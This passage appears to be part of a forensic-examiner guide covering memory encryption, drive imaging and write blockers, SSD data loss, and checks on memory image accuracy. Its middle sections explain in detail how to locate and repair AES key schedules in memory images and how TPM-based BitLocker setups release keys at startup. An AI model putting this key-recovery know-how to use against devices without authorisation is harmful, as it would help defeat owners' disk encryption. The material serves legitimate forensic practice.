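Intel and AMD have both added some protection against aliasing. Intel recommends a mode that attaches a cryptographic check to data in memory. This mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. AMD's current firmware checks for aliases when the machine starts. A check at startup can miss an interposer that begins redirecting addresses later, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that a cheap DDR4 interposer evaded this type of detection.

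Neither measure stops a passive interposer from recording repeated ciphertext. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine with a microcode update, so examiners can expect passive interposers to keep working on machines with current processors, under the same conditions as in the studies.

### Proposals to prove who holds a machine

Because a fix requires new hardware, several proposals instead let remote users check that a machine is in trustworthy hands. Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, is one of them:

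1. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each of its processors from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It issues a certificate containing that identifier, signed with its own key.
3. Before sending secrets to a machine, a user checks the normal attestation and compares its identifier with the one in the certificate.

If someone forges an attestation with a key stolen from another machine, the identifiers won't match. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel cloud machines. The Arm version ran only in an emulator, because no suitable hardware was available.

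Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX and TDX. AMD lets registered cloud providers sign SEV-SNP attestations with a key tied to the provider. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposed using a TPM to tie a confidential virtual machine to a particular data centre. Sakurai argues that this adds the TPM's weaknesses and takes hundreds of milliseconds, though Sakurai's employer develops the competing design.

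These schemes would make a forged attestation much less useful for obtaining new secrets, but they wouldn't stop an examiner from reading a machine, because they don't change the encryption. They also depend on the organisation keeping intruders away from its hardware. If the organisation lets an examiner in, the machine's certificate stays valid until the organisation revokes it.

### What to expect from an encrypted machine

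On a locked laptop such as Ana's, memory encryption and the IOMMU block most hardware methods of reading its memory, so the password matters even more. Restarting the laptop to turn off encryption in the firmware settings would not help, because data already in memory would still be encrypted with a key that the processor no longer has.

Memory encryption hardly matters on an ordinary server if its administrator cooperates and there is no reason to distrust the kernel. If the server runs confidential virtual machines, the administrator's software tool can still copy the hypervisor's memory, any ordinary virtual machines and the shared buffers. To read the private pages, the examiner needs someone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine to run a tool there. The server's operator can pause the virtual machine while the examiner asks for permission, preserving its data and key as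 long as the power stays on. If the hypervisor can read the ciphertext, two copies taken at different times will show which 16-byte blocks changed, which may establish that the virtual machine was active but not what it was doing.

A hostile server with encrypted memory is the hardest case. The examiner can try DMA if the server has a suitable slot and its IOMMU is off, and this may recover everything except the private pages of confidential virtual machines. If DMA fails, a software tool is the only remaining way to get plaintext, and the suspect kernel may falsify the tool's output. The examiner then loses less by pulling the power cord than on an unencrypted server, because the memory chips would have yielded nothing readable.

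## Copying storage and recovering its encryption keys

Copying a drive is usually less urgent than copying memory, but the image of an encrypted drive is unreadable without a key, which the examiner may have to find in the running machine's memory.

### Copying every sector

With a removable drive, the examiner works in this order:

1. Record the drive's make, model, serial number and labelled capacity.
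2. Connect the drive to the examiner's computer through a write blocker, and compare the capacity it reports with the label.
3. Look for storage outside the range of sectors that the drive normally presents.
4. Read every sector in order and save the contents as an image on another drive.
5. If the drive returns an error for a sector, log the sector's number and put zeros in its place.
6. Calculate a hash during the copy, calculate it again from the saved image, and record both.

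Copying files instead of sectors would be quicker but would miss deleted data. Deleting a file on a hard disk usually removes only the file system's record of it, and the contents stay in their sectors until something overwrites them. A hash of the disk image lets anyone check later that the image has not changed since the examiner made it.

How an examiner looks for extra storage depends on the type of drive. Drives that use the older ATA commands can have a host protected area or a device configuration overlay, two settings that make a drive report fewer sectors than it has. Most current solid-state drives, which store data in flash chips, use newer commands called NVMe and connect over PCIe. *NVM Express Drives and Digital Forensics* (Nikkel, 2016) explains that NVMe drives have neither setting but may contain several namespaces. Each namespace appears to the operating system as a separate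 device with its own sectors, so each needs its own image. An examiner should not try to remove a namespace to access the whole drive, because this may permanently destroy evidence.

Nikkel also warns that the connector does not reliably identify the type of drive. An NVMe drive and a non-NVMe drive may fit the same M.2 slot, so the examiner should look up the model number.

A hardware write blocker cannot be attached to a soldered drive, so software must block writes instead. Nikkel suggests starting the machine from a CD or a non-NVMe drive and using a modified NVMe driver that refuses to write to any NVMe drive. This protects the evidence from the examiner's own software, but not from hostile firmware, which runs before that software loads.

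### How a write blocker sorts commands

Operating systems write to drives automatically. For *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006), researchers at NIST recorded the commands that reached a drive while various systems started and shut down. Windows XP sent 967 write commands during startup and 272 during shutdown. One version of Red Hat Linux sent 763 and 402, plus 186 when the user logged in. Two versions of DOS sent none.

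A hardware write blocker splits the connection between the computer and the drive in two. It receives each command from the computer and handles it in one of four ways:

- It passes the command to the drive.
- It sends an equivalent command, which is necessary if the computer's side uses USB and the drive's side uses ATA.
- It answers the command itself, for example by giving a drive size that it has already looked up.
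- It blocks the command and reports either failure or success to the computer. Some operating systems lock up if certain commands fail, so a false report of success can be the safer choice.

The blocker must therefore sort commands correctly. NIST divides the operations they perform into four categories:

| Category | Operations |
|---|---|
| Modifying | Anything that changes the drive, could change it or prepares for a change; anything that alters its settings or how it appears to the computer; anything the standard does not define |
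| Read | Requests for data at particular locations on the drive |
| Information | Requests for other data, such as the drive's size |
| Other non-modifying | Any other harmless operation |

The modifying category is deliberately broad. A blocker can't identify these commands by name alone, because SECURITY ERASE UNIT wipes a drive without having "write" in its name. Write commands also vary between versions of the ATA standard. The NIST researchers listed 21 from seven versions, and only four appeared in every version. A blocker that stops only the writes its designers knew about may therefore pass a command introduced later. Treating undefined commands as modifying prevents this.

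NIST's final specification has four requirements:

1. The blocker never sends a modifying operation to the drive, whatever it receives from the computer.
2. It returns the data that a read command requests.
3. It returns information about the drive without changing anything that affects access, such as the number of sectors.
4. It passes on every error that the drive reports.

The first requirement protects the drive, while the others protect the image. For example, if a write blocker hid read errors, the image could contain gaps that nobody had logged.

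### Testing a write blocker

Testing a blocker by sending write commands through it and checking whether the drive has changed can give a false pass. Suppose a blocker stops only the write commands in the first five versions of the ATA standard, and the testers attach a drive that supports only the first four. The blocker lets through a write command from a later version, but the drive doesn't recognise it, so nothing changes. The blocker appears to work but would fail to protect a newer drive that supports the command.

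A bus analyser avoids this problem by recording every command on the wires between the blocker and the drive, including commands that have no effect. NIST defined four test methods, depending on whether the laboratory has an analyser and a program that can generate commands:

| Source of the commands | Without an analyser | With an analyser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operating systems and forensic tools | Operational: compare hashes of the drive before and after | Observational: record what reaches the drive |
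| A command generator | Indirect: write known data and look for it on the drive | Detailed: send every feasible command code and record what reaches the drive |

The National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* describes an early NIST test that used an analyser to check a USB write blocker called FastBloc FE. The blocker stopped every command that would have changed the drive.

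NIST's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* (2018) covers a newer product, the Tableau T6es-B. The testers sent 36 write commands over each of four connection types, and none changed the drive. However, 22 of the commands came from the ATA set, and the drive was a SAS model, which uses SCSI commands. Because the testers only looked for changes on the drive, they could have missed an ATA write that reached it but was not recognised. The test is therefore good evidence about the 14 SCSI commands and weaker evidence about the others.

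More recent tests show that how a laboratory uses a blocker matters. In *Forensics gone wrong*, Denzel describes how the security company SEC Consult tested four blockers, using a file dated June 2025. The Logicube Portable and the Tableau TK8u blocked all writes. The WiebeTech USB 3.1 passed writes to the drive and corrupted its contents when the testers used it with a virtual machine. The manufacturer permits its use only with physical machines, but an examiner who missed that restriction could damage evidence.

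On a physical machine, the same blocker and the WiebeTech Forensic UltraDock cached writes. The testers edited a file on a protected USB stick, saved it, and got a different hash when they read it back. The original file and hash returned once they disconnected and reconnected the stick. This caching could cause trouble in court. Windows automatically writes its own data to attached drives, so a hash taken at the end of an examination may not match the first one even though the drive hasn't changed.

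None of these results covers NVMe. Blockers designed for ATA and SCSI commands don't filter NVMe commands, and Nikkel found no NVMe blockers available for testing in 2016. Manufacturers now sell them. WiebeTech's *NVMe WriteBlocker*, for example, connects NVMe drives to a computer's USB port at up to 10 gigabits per second, so copying a 1 TB drive takes at least 13 minutes. NIST does not appear to have published a test of an NVMe blocker, although some of its reports are temporarily unavailable, according to its web page *Hardware Write Block* (2017, last updated February 2026). A laboratory that buys an NVMe blocker should first test it on a spare drive, using the same computer and software as in real cases.

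### What a solid-state drive does by itself

On a hard disk, a sector number normally refers to a fixed place on a magnetic platter. On a solid-state drive, that place can change, because flash memory must be erased before it can hold new data. The drive's controller, a small processor with its own firmware, writes the new data to an already erased location and then updates a map that links each sector number to a location in the flash chips.

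Suppose part of Ana's ledger is in sector 5,000, which the map links to flash location A. When she edits the ledger, the controller writes the new version to location B and updates the map. Reading sector 5,000 now returns only the new version. The old version remains in location A until the controller erases it, but the map no longer links any sector number to that location.

The controller can prepare blank space in advance if it has a list of sectors that are no longer in use. The operating system supplies this list through a command called TRIM, typically after someone deletes a file. Afonin (2025), in *What TRIM, DRAT, and DZAT Really Mean for SSD Forensics*, notes that the operating system, not the drive, controls when TRIM is sent. The controller erases the unused data later, during garbage collection. *SSD Forensic* (2023) identifies TRIM and garbage collection as the two processes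 that can destroy evidence on a solid-state drive.

Deleted data often becomes unreadable before the controller erases it. Rossmann Group, a commercial data recovery company, explains that the controller checks its map whenever a computer requests a sector. If TRIM has marked the sector as unused, the controller returns zeros, even if the flash cells still hold the old data. Not all drives do this, and some may return the old contents for a while.

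A write blocker can stop the examiner's computer from sending TRIM, since it is a modifying command, but it can't cancel TRIM commands that the suspect machine sent earlier or stop the controller's internal work. Bell and Boddington reported in *Solid State Drives* (2010) that a solid-state drive can destroy evidence without any instruction from a computer. They compared a 64 GB Corsair solid-state drive with an 80 GB Hitachi hard disk, according to TechCentral.ie's *SSD firmware destroys digital evidence*. According to the summary of their findings in SANS Internet Storm Center's *The SSD dilemma*, applying power can be enough for the controller to start rearranging sectors and filling them with zeros. *Black-box forensic and antiforensic characteristics of solid-state drives* (Bonetti, Viglione and colleagues, 2014) adds that some of this activity can continue on a drive that has power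 but no connection to a computer.

Results from one solid-state drive are weak evidence about other models. *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) tested 16 drives. Nearly all the deleted data was recoverable without TRIM, but at most 27 per cent of the blocks were recoverable with it, and the amount varied by controller manufacturer. Current operating systems generally send TRIM by default, so most deleted files on a modern internal drive are probably unrecoverable.

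Lost files can sometimes still be recovered from solid-state drives. *Static forensic analysis of file carving on SSDs* describes attempts to recover 88 files from two such drives. Foremost, a program that searches sectors for recognisable file contents, recovered 46 intact, and the forensic program Autopsy recovered 81. The drives must still have been returning the contents of those files, so TRIM had not taken effect on them.

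Files that nobody has deleted are much less of a concern, because the controller has to preserve them. This supports the conclusion of *Solid State Drive Forensics* (Vieyra, Scanlon and Le-Khac, 2019) that most procedures for hard disks still apply. The main change is that an examiner should leave a solid-state drive without power until everything is ready, then copy it immediately. Coastal Carolina University's *SSD Forensics* notes that if a machine loses power before the controller has erased the trimmed data, the data may survive until the drive next has power. If the controller resumes erasing data during the examination, a second image may have a different hash from the first, even with a perfect write blocker.

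The controller's firmware may also be hostile. *Pandora's Box in Your SSD* (2024) presents a malicious NVMe drive that runs Linux as its firmware and can attack the Windows or Linux computer it is plugged into. The researchers built the drive themselves, so it isn't evidence of how common such drives are. An examiner who suspects one shouldn't connect it directly to a PCIe slot, where it might be able to use DMA to attack the examiner's computer. A blocker with a USB connection should prevent that, but it can't detect whether the drive is returning false sectors.

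### Reading the flash chips

An examiner can bypass the controller by removing the flash chips from the drive and reading them with separate equipment. The resulting copy may include trimmed files and old versions of edited files, such as the earlier ledger in location A. This method also avoids relying on firmware that may be hostile.

The controller spreads data across several chips, adds error-correction data, and on some drives compresses what it stores. An examiner working from the chips' raw contents has to reverse these steps and work out which sector each piece belonged to. Removing the chips can damage them, and any data that garbage collection has already erased is gone. Rossmann Group says recovering trimmed data requires a laboratory and is possible only for a short time. The company sells this service, so its account is better evidence of how the process works than of how often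 it succeeds.

Encryption by the controller defeats this method. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything before storing it, so the chips contain only ciphertext. Some drives do this even if the owner has never set a password. If no password is set, the examiner can read plaintext through the controller but not from the chips, so removing the chips may destroy the only practical way of reading the drive.

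Encryption by the operating system is less of an obstacle if the examiner has the key. Programs such as BitLocker encrypt each sector differently depending on its position on the drive. To decrypt old ciphertext recovered from the chips, the examiner must first work out its original sector number.

### Why a mounted disk's key is in memory

Disk encryption software needs the key every time a program reads or writes a file. Halderman and colleagues found that all the disk encryption systems they studied kept the key in memory while the disk was mounted, meaning that the operating system had made it available for use. Locking the screen or putting the computer to sleep did not remove the key.

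These systems also stored an expanded form of the key, which makes it much easier to find. The standard cipher AES, with a 128-bit key, encrypts each block of data in ten rounds. It uses 11 round keys of 128 bits each, and the first is the original key. Calculating the others again for every block would waste time, so the software calculates them once and stores the full set, called the key schedule. Its size is:

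11 × 128 = 1,408 bits, or 176 bytes

The schedule for a 256-bit AES key occupies 240 bytes.

### Finding the key schedule

The simplest way to find a key is to try every position in the memory image. If keys start only at every fourth byte, a 1 GB image has about 268 million positions to try. The examiner could take 128 bits from each position and test whether they decrypt a sector into something recognisable. This works on a perfect image, but a single wrong bit in the key makes the test fail.

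Halderman and colleagues instead searched for the relationships within a key schedule. The schedule for a 128-bit key consists of 44 words of 32 bits each, and the first four words are the key. Each later word is the XOR of the word four places earlier and the word immediately before it. For every fourth word, AES first rearranges and substitutes the bytes of the preceding word.

Their program, keyfind, works through the image as follows:

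1. It treats the 176 bytes starting at the current position as a possible key schedule.
2. It calculates what each later word should be from the words around it, and counts the bits that differ from those in the image.
3. If the total is small enough, it reports the first 16 bytes as a likely key.
4. It moves forward one byte and repeats the process.

A schedule has 40 calculated words, or 1,280 bits to compare. About 640 of those bits would differ by chance in random data, while none would differ in an undamaged schedule. Some repetitive data can nearly satisfy these relationships by accident, so keyfind also discards candidates that aren't random enough to be keys.

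The program has to allow some errors if the image comes from memory chips that lost power. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the bits have decayed, as in the best of the modules that 3mdeb tested. The expected number of wrong bits in the schedule is:

1,408 × 0.001 ≈ 1.4

If the errors fall at random, the chance that all 1,408 bits of the schedule are intact is 0.999¹⁴⁰⁸, or about 24 per cent. A search for a perfect schedule would therefore miss the key about three times out of four. But each wrong bit causes only a few mismatches, so a schedule with one or two wrong bits is still easy to tell apart from random data, which produces about 640 mismatches.

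### Repairing a damaged key

At this level of decay, there is an 88 per cent chance that all 128 bits of the key are intact. At 10 per cent decay, the chance is less than one in 700,000, and up to about 141 bits of the schedule may be wrong. The examiner then has to use the rest of the schedule to repair the key.

The relationships between words show where errors are likely to be. For example, the sixth word should equal the second word XOR the fifth. Suppose the image contains these values for one byte of each:

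| Word | Byte in the image | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0x3A | 00111010 |
| Fifth | 0x5C | 01011100 |
| Sixth | 0x62 | 01100010 |

0x3A XOR 0x5C is 0x66, or 01100110, so the sixth word's byte differs from the expected value in one bit. Any of the three words could contain the error. But if this part of memory decays towards 0, a wrong bit is almost certainly a 1 that has become a 0. The fifth word has a 1 in that position, so the error is probably in the second or sixth word. Both words appear in other relationships in the schedule, which help to identify the wrong one.

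The full method extends this reasoning to groups of seven bytes, each made up of four bytes of the key and the three bytes of the next round key that they determine. For each group, the program ranks the possible values of the four key bytes by how likely they are to have produced the seven bytes in the image after decay. It then combines the best candidates from the four groups into complete keys, expands each key into a full schedule and checks the schedule against the image.

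With this method, Halderman and colleagues rebuilt nearly any 128-bit AES key within a few seconds at 10 per cent decay. At 30 per cent decay, they recovered about half the keys within 30 seconds. By comparison, a program that tried keys similar to the damaged one took 20 minutes to correct seven wrong bits and would have needed about ten days to correct 11.

In most of the DDR4 and DDR5 modules that 3mdeb tested without cooling, the data had decayed too far for this repair. An image made by DMA or with a software tool has no decay, so the examiner can usually skip the repair and start the search.

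### Tests on disk encryption products

Halderman and colleagues tested their tools on BitLocker, Apple's FileVault, TrueCrypt, and the Linux systems dm-crypt and Loop-AES. They automated the whole process for BitLocker. The user cut the power to a running Windows Vista machine, connected a USB drive and restarted from it. Their program then copied memory, searched for keys, tried the candidates and opened the encrypted disk. This took about 25 minutes on a laptop with 2 GB of memory.

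With FileVault, the search immediately found the AES key. That key alone could decrypt 4,080 of every 4,096 bytes on the disk, and the rest required a second key that was also in memory. The researchers also found several copies of the user's login password in memory, which can help when other files or disks use the same password.

Loop-AES used 65 keys. To keep them from leaving permanent traces in the memory chips, it stored a second copy of each key schedule with every bit inverted and regularly swapped the two. The inverted copies made the keys easier to find, because few other programs store data in such pairs. They also helped to correct errors.

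These tests date from 2008, and current versions may store their keys differently. If the encrypted disk was mounted when the memory was copied, an examiner should still search that memory, because the search takes little effort and disk encryption software must keep its key somewhere while it runs.

### When the key is not in memory

If the machine is off, turning it on may return the key to memory, depending on how the owner set up the encryption. With BitLocker's basic setting, the TPM releases the key during startup, before anyone logs in. Halderman and colleagues point out that this makes even a machine that has been off for a long time vulnerable. The examiner can turn it on, wait for the login screen and then try to copy memory.

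Starting the computer to read the key from memory lets the operating system write to the drive, so the examiner should image the encrypted sectors first, if that is possible without disturbing the conditions under which the TPM releases the key. The IOMMU, memory encryption and memory chips that lose their contents quickly make reading the key much harder than it was in 2008. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key it releases travels over wires on the motherboard, where a suitable probe may be able to record it.

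The owner can stop the TPM from releasing the key automatically by requiring a password or a USB key at startup. The examiner then also needs the password or USB key, or a recovery key. BitLocker does the encryption rather than the TPM, so once the TPM has released the key, BitLocker keeps it in memory like any other disk encryption program, and the examiner can search for it there.

A self-encrypting drive doesn't need to put its encryption key in the computer's memory. In the basic design that Halderman and colleagues describe, software loads the key into a write-only register in the drive's controller, which then encrypts and decrypts every sector. Halderman and colleagues hadn't tested any products, but they warned that the drive must erase the register whenever the computer restarts or the drive is moved to another machine, even if the drive stays powered. Otherwise, someone could start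 their own operating system and read everything on the drive. An examiner can't count on finding this weakness in a current product. Such drives are still sold for servers, and DigiStor (2026) published a security specification for one range in June.

Some computers keep the key in a secure processor separate from the main one. Recent Macs do this and encrypt their internal storage with hardware between the flash chips and main memory, so an examiner cannot get the key by searching memory or removing the chips.

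Software can also keep a disk key only in the main processor's registers and recalculate the round keys as it needs them. This slows encryption but leaves no key schedule in memory, so the examiner needs a working debug port to read the key before the power goes off.

In all these cases, an examiner with a login can still copy an unlocked disk through software without finding the key. On a hostile host, the examiner should also image the encrypted drive after shutdown and compare the two copies if they later obtain a key.

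### What an encrypted image still offers

An encrypted drive image can become readable years later if a recovery key turns up in an employer's records or the owner agrees to give a password.

The examiner may also be able to guess the password. TrueCrypt, for example, encrypts its disk keys with another key derived from the password and stores them in a header. An examiner with the image can test guesses on many computers at once, which may find a weak password quickly but will probably never find a long random one. If the key also depends on a TPM, a secure processor or a self-encrypting drive, the examiner has to test guesses through the original hardware, which can limit the number of attempts.

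Even on an encrypted drive, the files that start the computer are usually unencrypted, and they can identify the operating system and the encryption product. If the operating system sent TRIM commands for unused space, the sectors that return zeros may show roughly how full the disk was. NVMe drives also keep counters, and Nikkel's examples include the hours of use, the amount of data written and the number of times the drive was switched on. Recording these counters at capture can help show whether somebody used the drive afterwards, although they come from the drive's own firmware.

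If the examiner copied memory before the machine lost power, the image may contain parts of documents that were open when the copy was made. The examiner can read those parts even without finding the disk key. For Ana's laptop, a few pages of the ledger from memory might be enough to answer the examiner's question, even though the rest of the file stays encrypted on the drive.

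## Checking that a copy is accurate

An examiner who finds part of Ana's ledger in a memory image still has to decide how far to trust the image. The reader may have miscopied some values, the laptop may have changed its memory during the copy, or a hostile host may have supplied false data. A hash detects none of these problems, so the examiner needs other checks.

### Correctness, atomicity and integrity

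Vömel and Freiling (2012), in *Correctness, Atomicity, and Integrity*, defined three criteria for judging a memory image.

An image is correct if it holds the values that memory stored. If a tool writes zeros in place of a page it couldn't read, that part of the image is incorrect. Bits that decay after a power cut also make the image less correct. An image with 0.1 per cent of its bits wrong is 99.9 per cent correct.

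An image is atomic if it shows no inconsistencies caused by activity during the copying. Suppose a program moves €100 from account A to account B by subtracting it from A and then adding it to B. If the reader copies A before the transfer and B afterwards, the €100 appears in both accounts. This image isn't atomic, because it contains the addition to B without the earlier subtraction from A. If the reader instead copies A after the subtraction and B before the addition, the €100 appears in neither account, but the image is atomic because memory was in that state between the two steps.

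Integrity means that the copying did not change the source. Formally, a page of memory has integrity if its contents stay the same from the moment the examiner decides to make the image until the tool copies them. If the tool loads its own code over part of a deleted message, the image contains the code instead of that part of the message. That copy is correct but lacks integrity. Changes by the host's own programs count too, so a slow copy loses integrity even if the tool writes nothing to memory.

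*Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling, 2025) proposes a stricter form of atomicity. Under the 2012 definition, an image can count as atomic even if it combines values that were never in memory at the same time, provided they come from two programs that did not affect each other. The stricter definition aims for the equivalent of an instantaneous snapshot, although the tool may still copy different parts at different times.

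A removed drive meets these criteria much more easily than running memory does. No host program is changing it, and a write blocker that works as tested stops the examiner's computer from changing it. A solid-state drive may still rearrange its own data.

### A page table that leads to the wrong data

Most tools copy memory in order of physical address, so they may copy a page table long before the pages it refers to. Suppose Ana's laptop is running an accounting program while a DMA reader copies its memory at 190 MB per second:

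| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The reader copies the accounting program's page table from physical address 0x01200000. One entry pairs page 0x403 with frame 0x7F2C1, which holds part of the ledger. |
| 4 seconds | The accounting program closes, and the kernel frees the frame. |
| 6 seconds | The kernel gives the frame to a web browser, which stores part of a news article there. |
| 11.2 seconds | The reader reaches frame 0x7F2C1 and copies the article. |

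The image still contains the old page table entry, so forensic software that follows that entry finds the article and attributes it to the accounting program. The ledger page is missing, even though every value in the image was in memory when the reader copied it.

The browser's page table might expose the error. If the reader copied that table after the browser received the frame, the frame will appear to belong to both programs. This may alert the examiner, although programs often share pages legitimately. If the reader copied the table earlier, nothing in it will contradict the false result.

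In *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025), Oliveri and Balzarotti found this kind of error in two of ten test images. In one, memory pages from the program that manages the Linux graphical environment appeared to belong to an office suite and an email program.

### How acquisition methods compare

In *Evaluating atomicity, and integrity of correct memory acquisition methods*, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) compared 12 acquisition tools and methods on a Windows 7 desktop with 2 GiB of memory. They wrote a program that filled many regions of memory with a counter and kept increasing it. The counter value in each region of the finished image showed when the tool had copied that region.

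They calculated two figures from these values. The atomicity delta is the highest counter value minus the lowest. The integrity delta is the average value minus the value when the copy began. For example, suppose the counter was 0 when the copy began. If four regions contain 0, 0, 40 and 0, the atomicity delta is 40 and the integrity delta is 10. If all four contain 42, the atomicity delta is 0 because the tool copied them at the same moment, but the integrity delta is 42 because that moment came well after the copy began.

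The table below gives the worst results for each group of methods that copied all of memory. Lower figures are better.

| Method | Atomicity delta | Integrity delta |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pausing a virtual or emulated machine | 1 | 27 to 35 |
| Restarting and reading what remains in memory | 1 | 44 to 63 |
| Software tools in the kernel | 13,151 to 15,711 | 5,682 to 8,500 |
| DMA over FireWire | 43,898 | 22,057 |

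Restarting the machine did well because it stopped the counter program at once. But Gruhn and Freiling assumed the images were correct, and they restarted without cutting the power so that bits wouldn't decay. Their figures therefore don't show that an image made after a power cut is accurate. The counter steps also depend on the hardware, so results from different machines aren't directly comparable.

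FireWire's poor result is more surprising, because Rzepka, Ottmann and Freiling describe DMA as a method known for high atomicity. Speed may explain the disagreement, since a DMA reader doesn't normally stop the processor and FireWire was the slowest method in the 2016 tests. A current FPGA reader gives memory much less time to change, but the FireWire figures don't show how it would compare with current software tools.

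### Errors in images of running machines

About one in five of the images that Gruhn and Freiling made with kernel tools had inconsistent page tables. They repeated those measurements until they got usable images, but an examiner often can't make another copy.

Pagani, Fedorov and Balzarotti (2019), in *Introducing the Temporal Dimension to Memory Forensics*, measured how such errors affect an investigation. They used the software tool LiME to copy the 8 GB memory of a Linux virtual machine. They made ten copies in each of three situations: a Firefox browser with five tabs open, a web server handling 15 requests per second, and a desktop infected with real malware.

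Linux records each process's memory regions in both a list and a tree, and stores the number of regions separately. The researchers compared this stored number with the number of entries they could reach through the list and through the tree. At least one count differed from the stored number for every Firefox process, 78 per cent of the web server's processes and 80 per cent of the malware processes.

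A mismatch can be harmless, for example if a program added a region just after LiME copied the stored number. But in every Firefox image, an examiner who relied on the list would have missed the program's code and its stack, the area that records running functions and their local variables.

Pagani and colleagues then tried to reconstruct which functions a compression program was running. They succeeded without errors in only one of ten images. LiME had copied all the program's stack pages within a quarter of a second in that image, but had usually copied them many seconds apart in the others.

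Oliveri and Balzarotti obtained more precise counts by recording a virtual machine during the copy, then replaying the recording to track every change the kernel made to memory. Their Linux desktop had 4 GiB of memory and several office programs open, but nobody was using it. Each of the ten images had between 3 and 569 page table errors. About 23 per cent of the kernel's main records of running processes also had some inconsistency.

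Oliveri and Balzarotti regard their results as a lower bound because the machine was idle and had only one processor core. That view is reasonable for similar software copies of busy servers. But copying 4 GiB took about nine minutes on average, while an FPGA reader at 190 MB per second would need 23 seconds, so the counts may be too high for a fast hardware copy.

The choice of software tool also affects how much data the kernel writes to memory during the copy. In their tests, it wrote 68 GiB with a tool that ran as an ordinary program and 38 GiB with LiME, which runs inside the kernel. For a software copy of a physical Linux machine, they recommend a kernel tool that sends the image over the network.

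### Halting the processor

If the processor is stopped throughout the copying, no program can change memory during that time. This is easy on a virtual machine, which can be paused from its hypervisor. Stopping a physical machine's processor requires a debug port or special software, and every core has to stop.

Halting can still catch the kernel halfway through an update. If the kernel is adding a process to a list and has changed only one of the two necessary links, forensic software may find the process when it follows the list in one direction but not the other. Pagani and colleagues point out that this affects only the few records the kernel was changing at that moment, so it can't explain errors across most of a machine's processes.

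The halt may also damage the session. Remote computers may close their connections when they receive no replies, and a device may keep writing to memory by DMA. Oliveri and Balzarotti warn that a Linux tool that blocks interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, can crash the kernel modules that manage hardware. The target of DCILeech, which copies memory through a debug port, also crashed regularly during long copies.

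Copy-on-write avoids a long halt. At a chosen moment, the system write-protects every memory page. If a program tries to change a page, the system saves the old contents before allowing the change. The finished image shows memory as it was at that moment, even though programs kept running. Ottmann and colleagues say copy-on-write can satisfy their stricter definition of atomicity. But it needs software that controls the page tables, and an examiner can't trust such software on a hostile host.

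Another approach is to copy related pages together. Pagani and colleagues modified LiME to copy each program's page tables, stack and kernel records before the rest of memory. The errors they had measured disappeared. Their version can also record when it copied each page, which added about two seconds to an 84-second copy. An examiner can use these times to judge whether two pieces of data are likely to belong together. But the tool finds related pages through the kernel's records, so a hostile kernel could hide a process from the first stage of the copy.

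### What a hash proves

If another expert hashes the image two years later and gets the same value the examiner recorded, the image is almost certainly identical, bit for bit. This check requires a current hash function such as SHA-256, because researchers have found ways to create different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. The examiner must also keep the recorded hash separate from the image, because otherwise someone could replace both.

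A hash does not prove that the source returned accurate data. If a hostile kernel gives the acquisition tool a page of zeros instead of the page that contains malicious code, the tool calculates a valid hash of a false image, and the hash will match every time someone checks it.

Two accurate images of a running machine will have different hashes because its memory keeps changing. Hashing each memory page separately is more useful because the examiner can then ignore pages that normally change and investigate any that should have stayed the same.

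### False data from the host or drive

Removing a drive protects the examiner from a hostile operating system, but hostile drive firmware can still return false sectors. Researchers have also shown that software controlling the host's hardware settings can corrupt or block even hardware-based acquisition.

Copying errors can look like deliberate interference. Oliveri and Balzarotti note that a page table error can make one program's code appear inside another, which may look like a code injection attack. An error in another record can make a process appear to have fewer privileges than it really had. If possible, the examiner should make a second image before drawing a conclusion, because a copying error will probably not recur in the same place, while injected code may still be there.

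### Comparing two independent paths

The most direct check is to copy the same data through two paths and compare the results. Carrier and Grand tested their Tribble card by comparing its copy with one made by dd. An examiner can use the same approach to look for falsified data on a hostile computer.

Comparing memory images works best on contents that rarely change, such as the kernel's code and its list of loaded modules. If a DMA image contains a module that is missing from a software tool's image, the kernel may have hidden it from the tool. For a drive, the examiner can compare files copied through the running system with an image made later through a write blocker, allowing for changes in between.

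Two ways of reading data are independent only if no single component can falsify both. Two software tools that rely on the same kernel can return the same false data. A DMA reader avoids the kernel's copying functions, but an intruder who controls the kernel may also control the IOMMU. Two copies of a drive both pass through its controller, so they could contain the same false sectors unless the examiner can read the flash chips directly.

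Comparing two records within one image is a weaker check. An examiner who suspects an error in Linux's list of memory regions can instead follow the tree that records the same regions, but Oliveri and Balzarotti found some regions with errors in both. Searching the whole image for data that looks like a process record was more reliable, because it doesn't depend on links between pages. It was the only one of the 33 analysis functions they examined that their tests didn't affect.

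### Looking for missing address ranges

The examiner adds up the address ranges in the image and compares the total with the capacity on the memory modules' labels. A small shortfall is normal. Gruhn and Freiling's desktop had a 2,048 MiB module, but Windows could use only 2,038 MiB because the firmware and devices took the rest. An image of only 1,900 MiB from that machine would need an explanation.

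An image's usefulness depends on which parts of memory are missing, as well as how much. Many computers reserve some addresses below 4 GiB for devices and move part of the memory above that limit. On the 2016 test machine, 102 MiB was above 4 GiB, where FireWire couldn't reach it. In some tests, this region contained a record that the researchers needed to reassemble their program's memory. Without that record, the image was useless for the measurement, even though it included most of the machine's memory.

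Software tools normally get the list of valid memory ranges from the kernel, which received it from the firmware at startup. A hostile kernel could leave out a range, so the examiner should compare the list with one from an identical, trusted machine. The examiner should also check the log for failed reads and look for long stretches of zeros, although unused memory often contains zeros too.

This check can't detect false contents in a range that is present. It may also miss a hidden region small enough to be mistaken for memory the firmware uses.

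### Comparing memory with storage and network records

Program code in memory should largely match the program's file on the drive. The examiner can compare the memory image with the drive image, but an intruder may have changed the program in both, so a fresh copy from the software's publisher is a better reference. Some differences are normal because the operating system adjusts addresses when it loads a program. Code with no matching file is suspicious, though some legitimate programs generate code as they run. The comparison can miss an attack that changes only a program's data.

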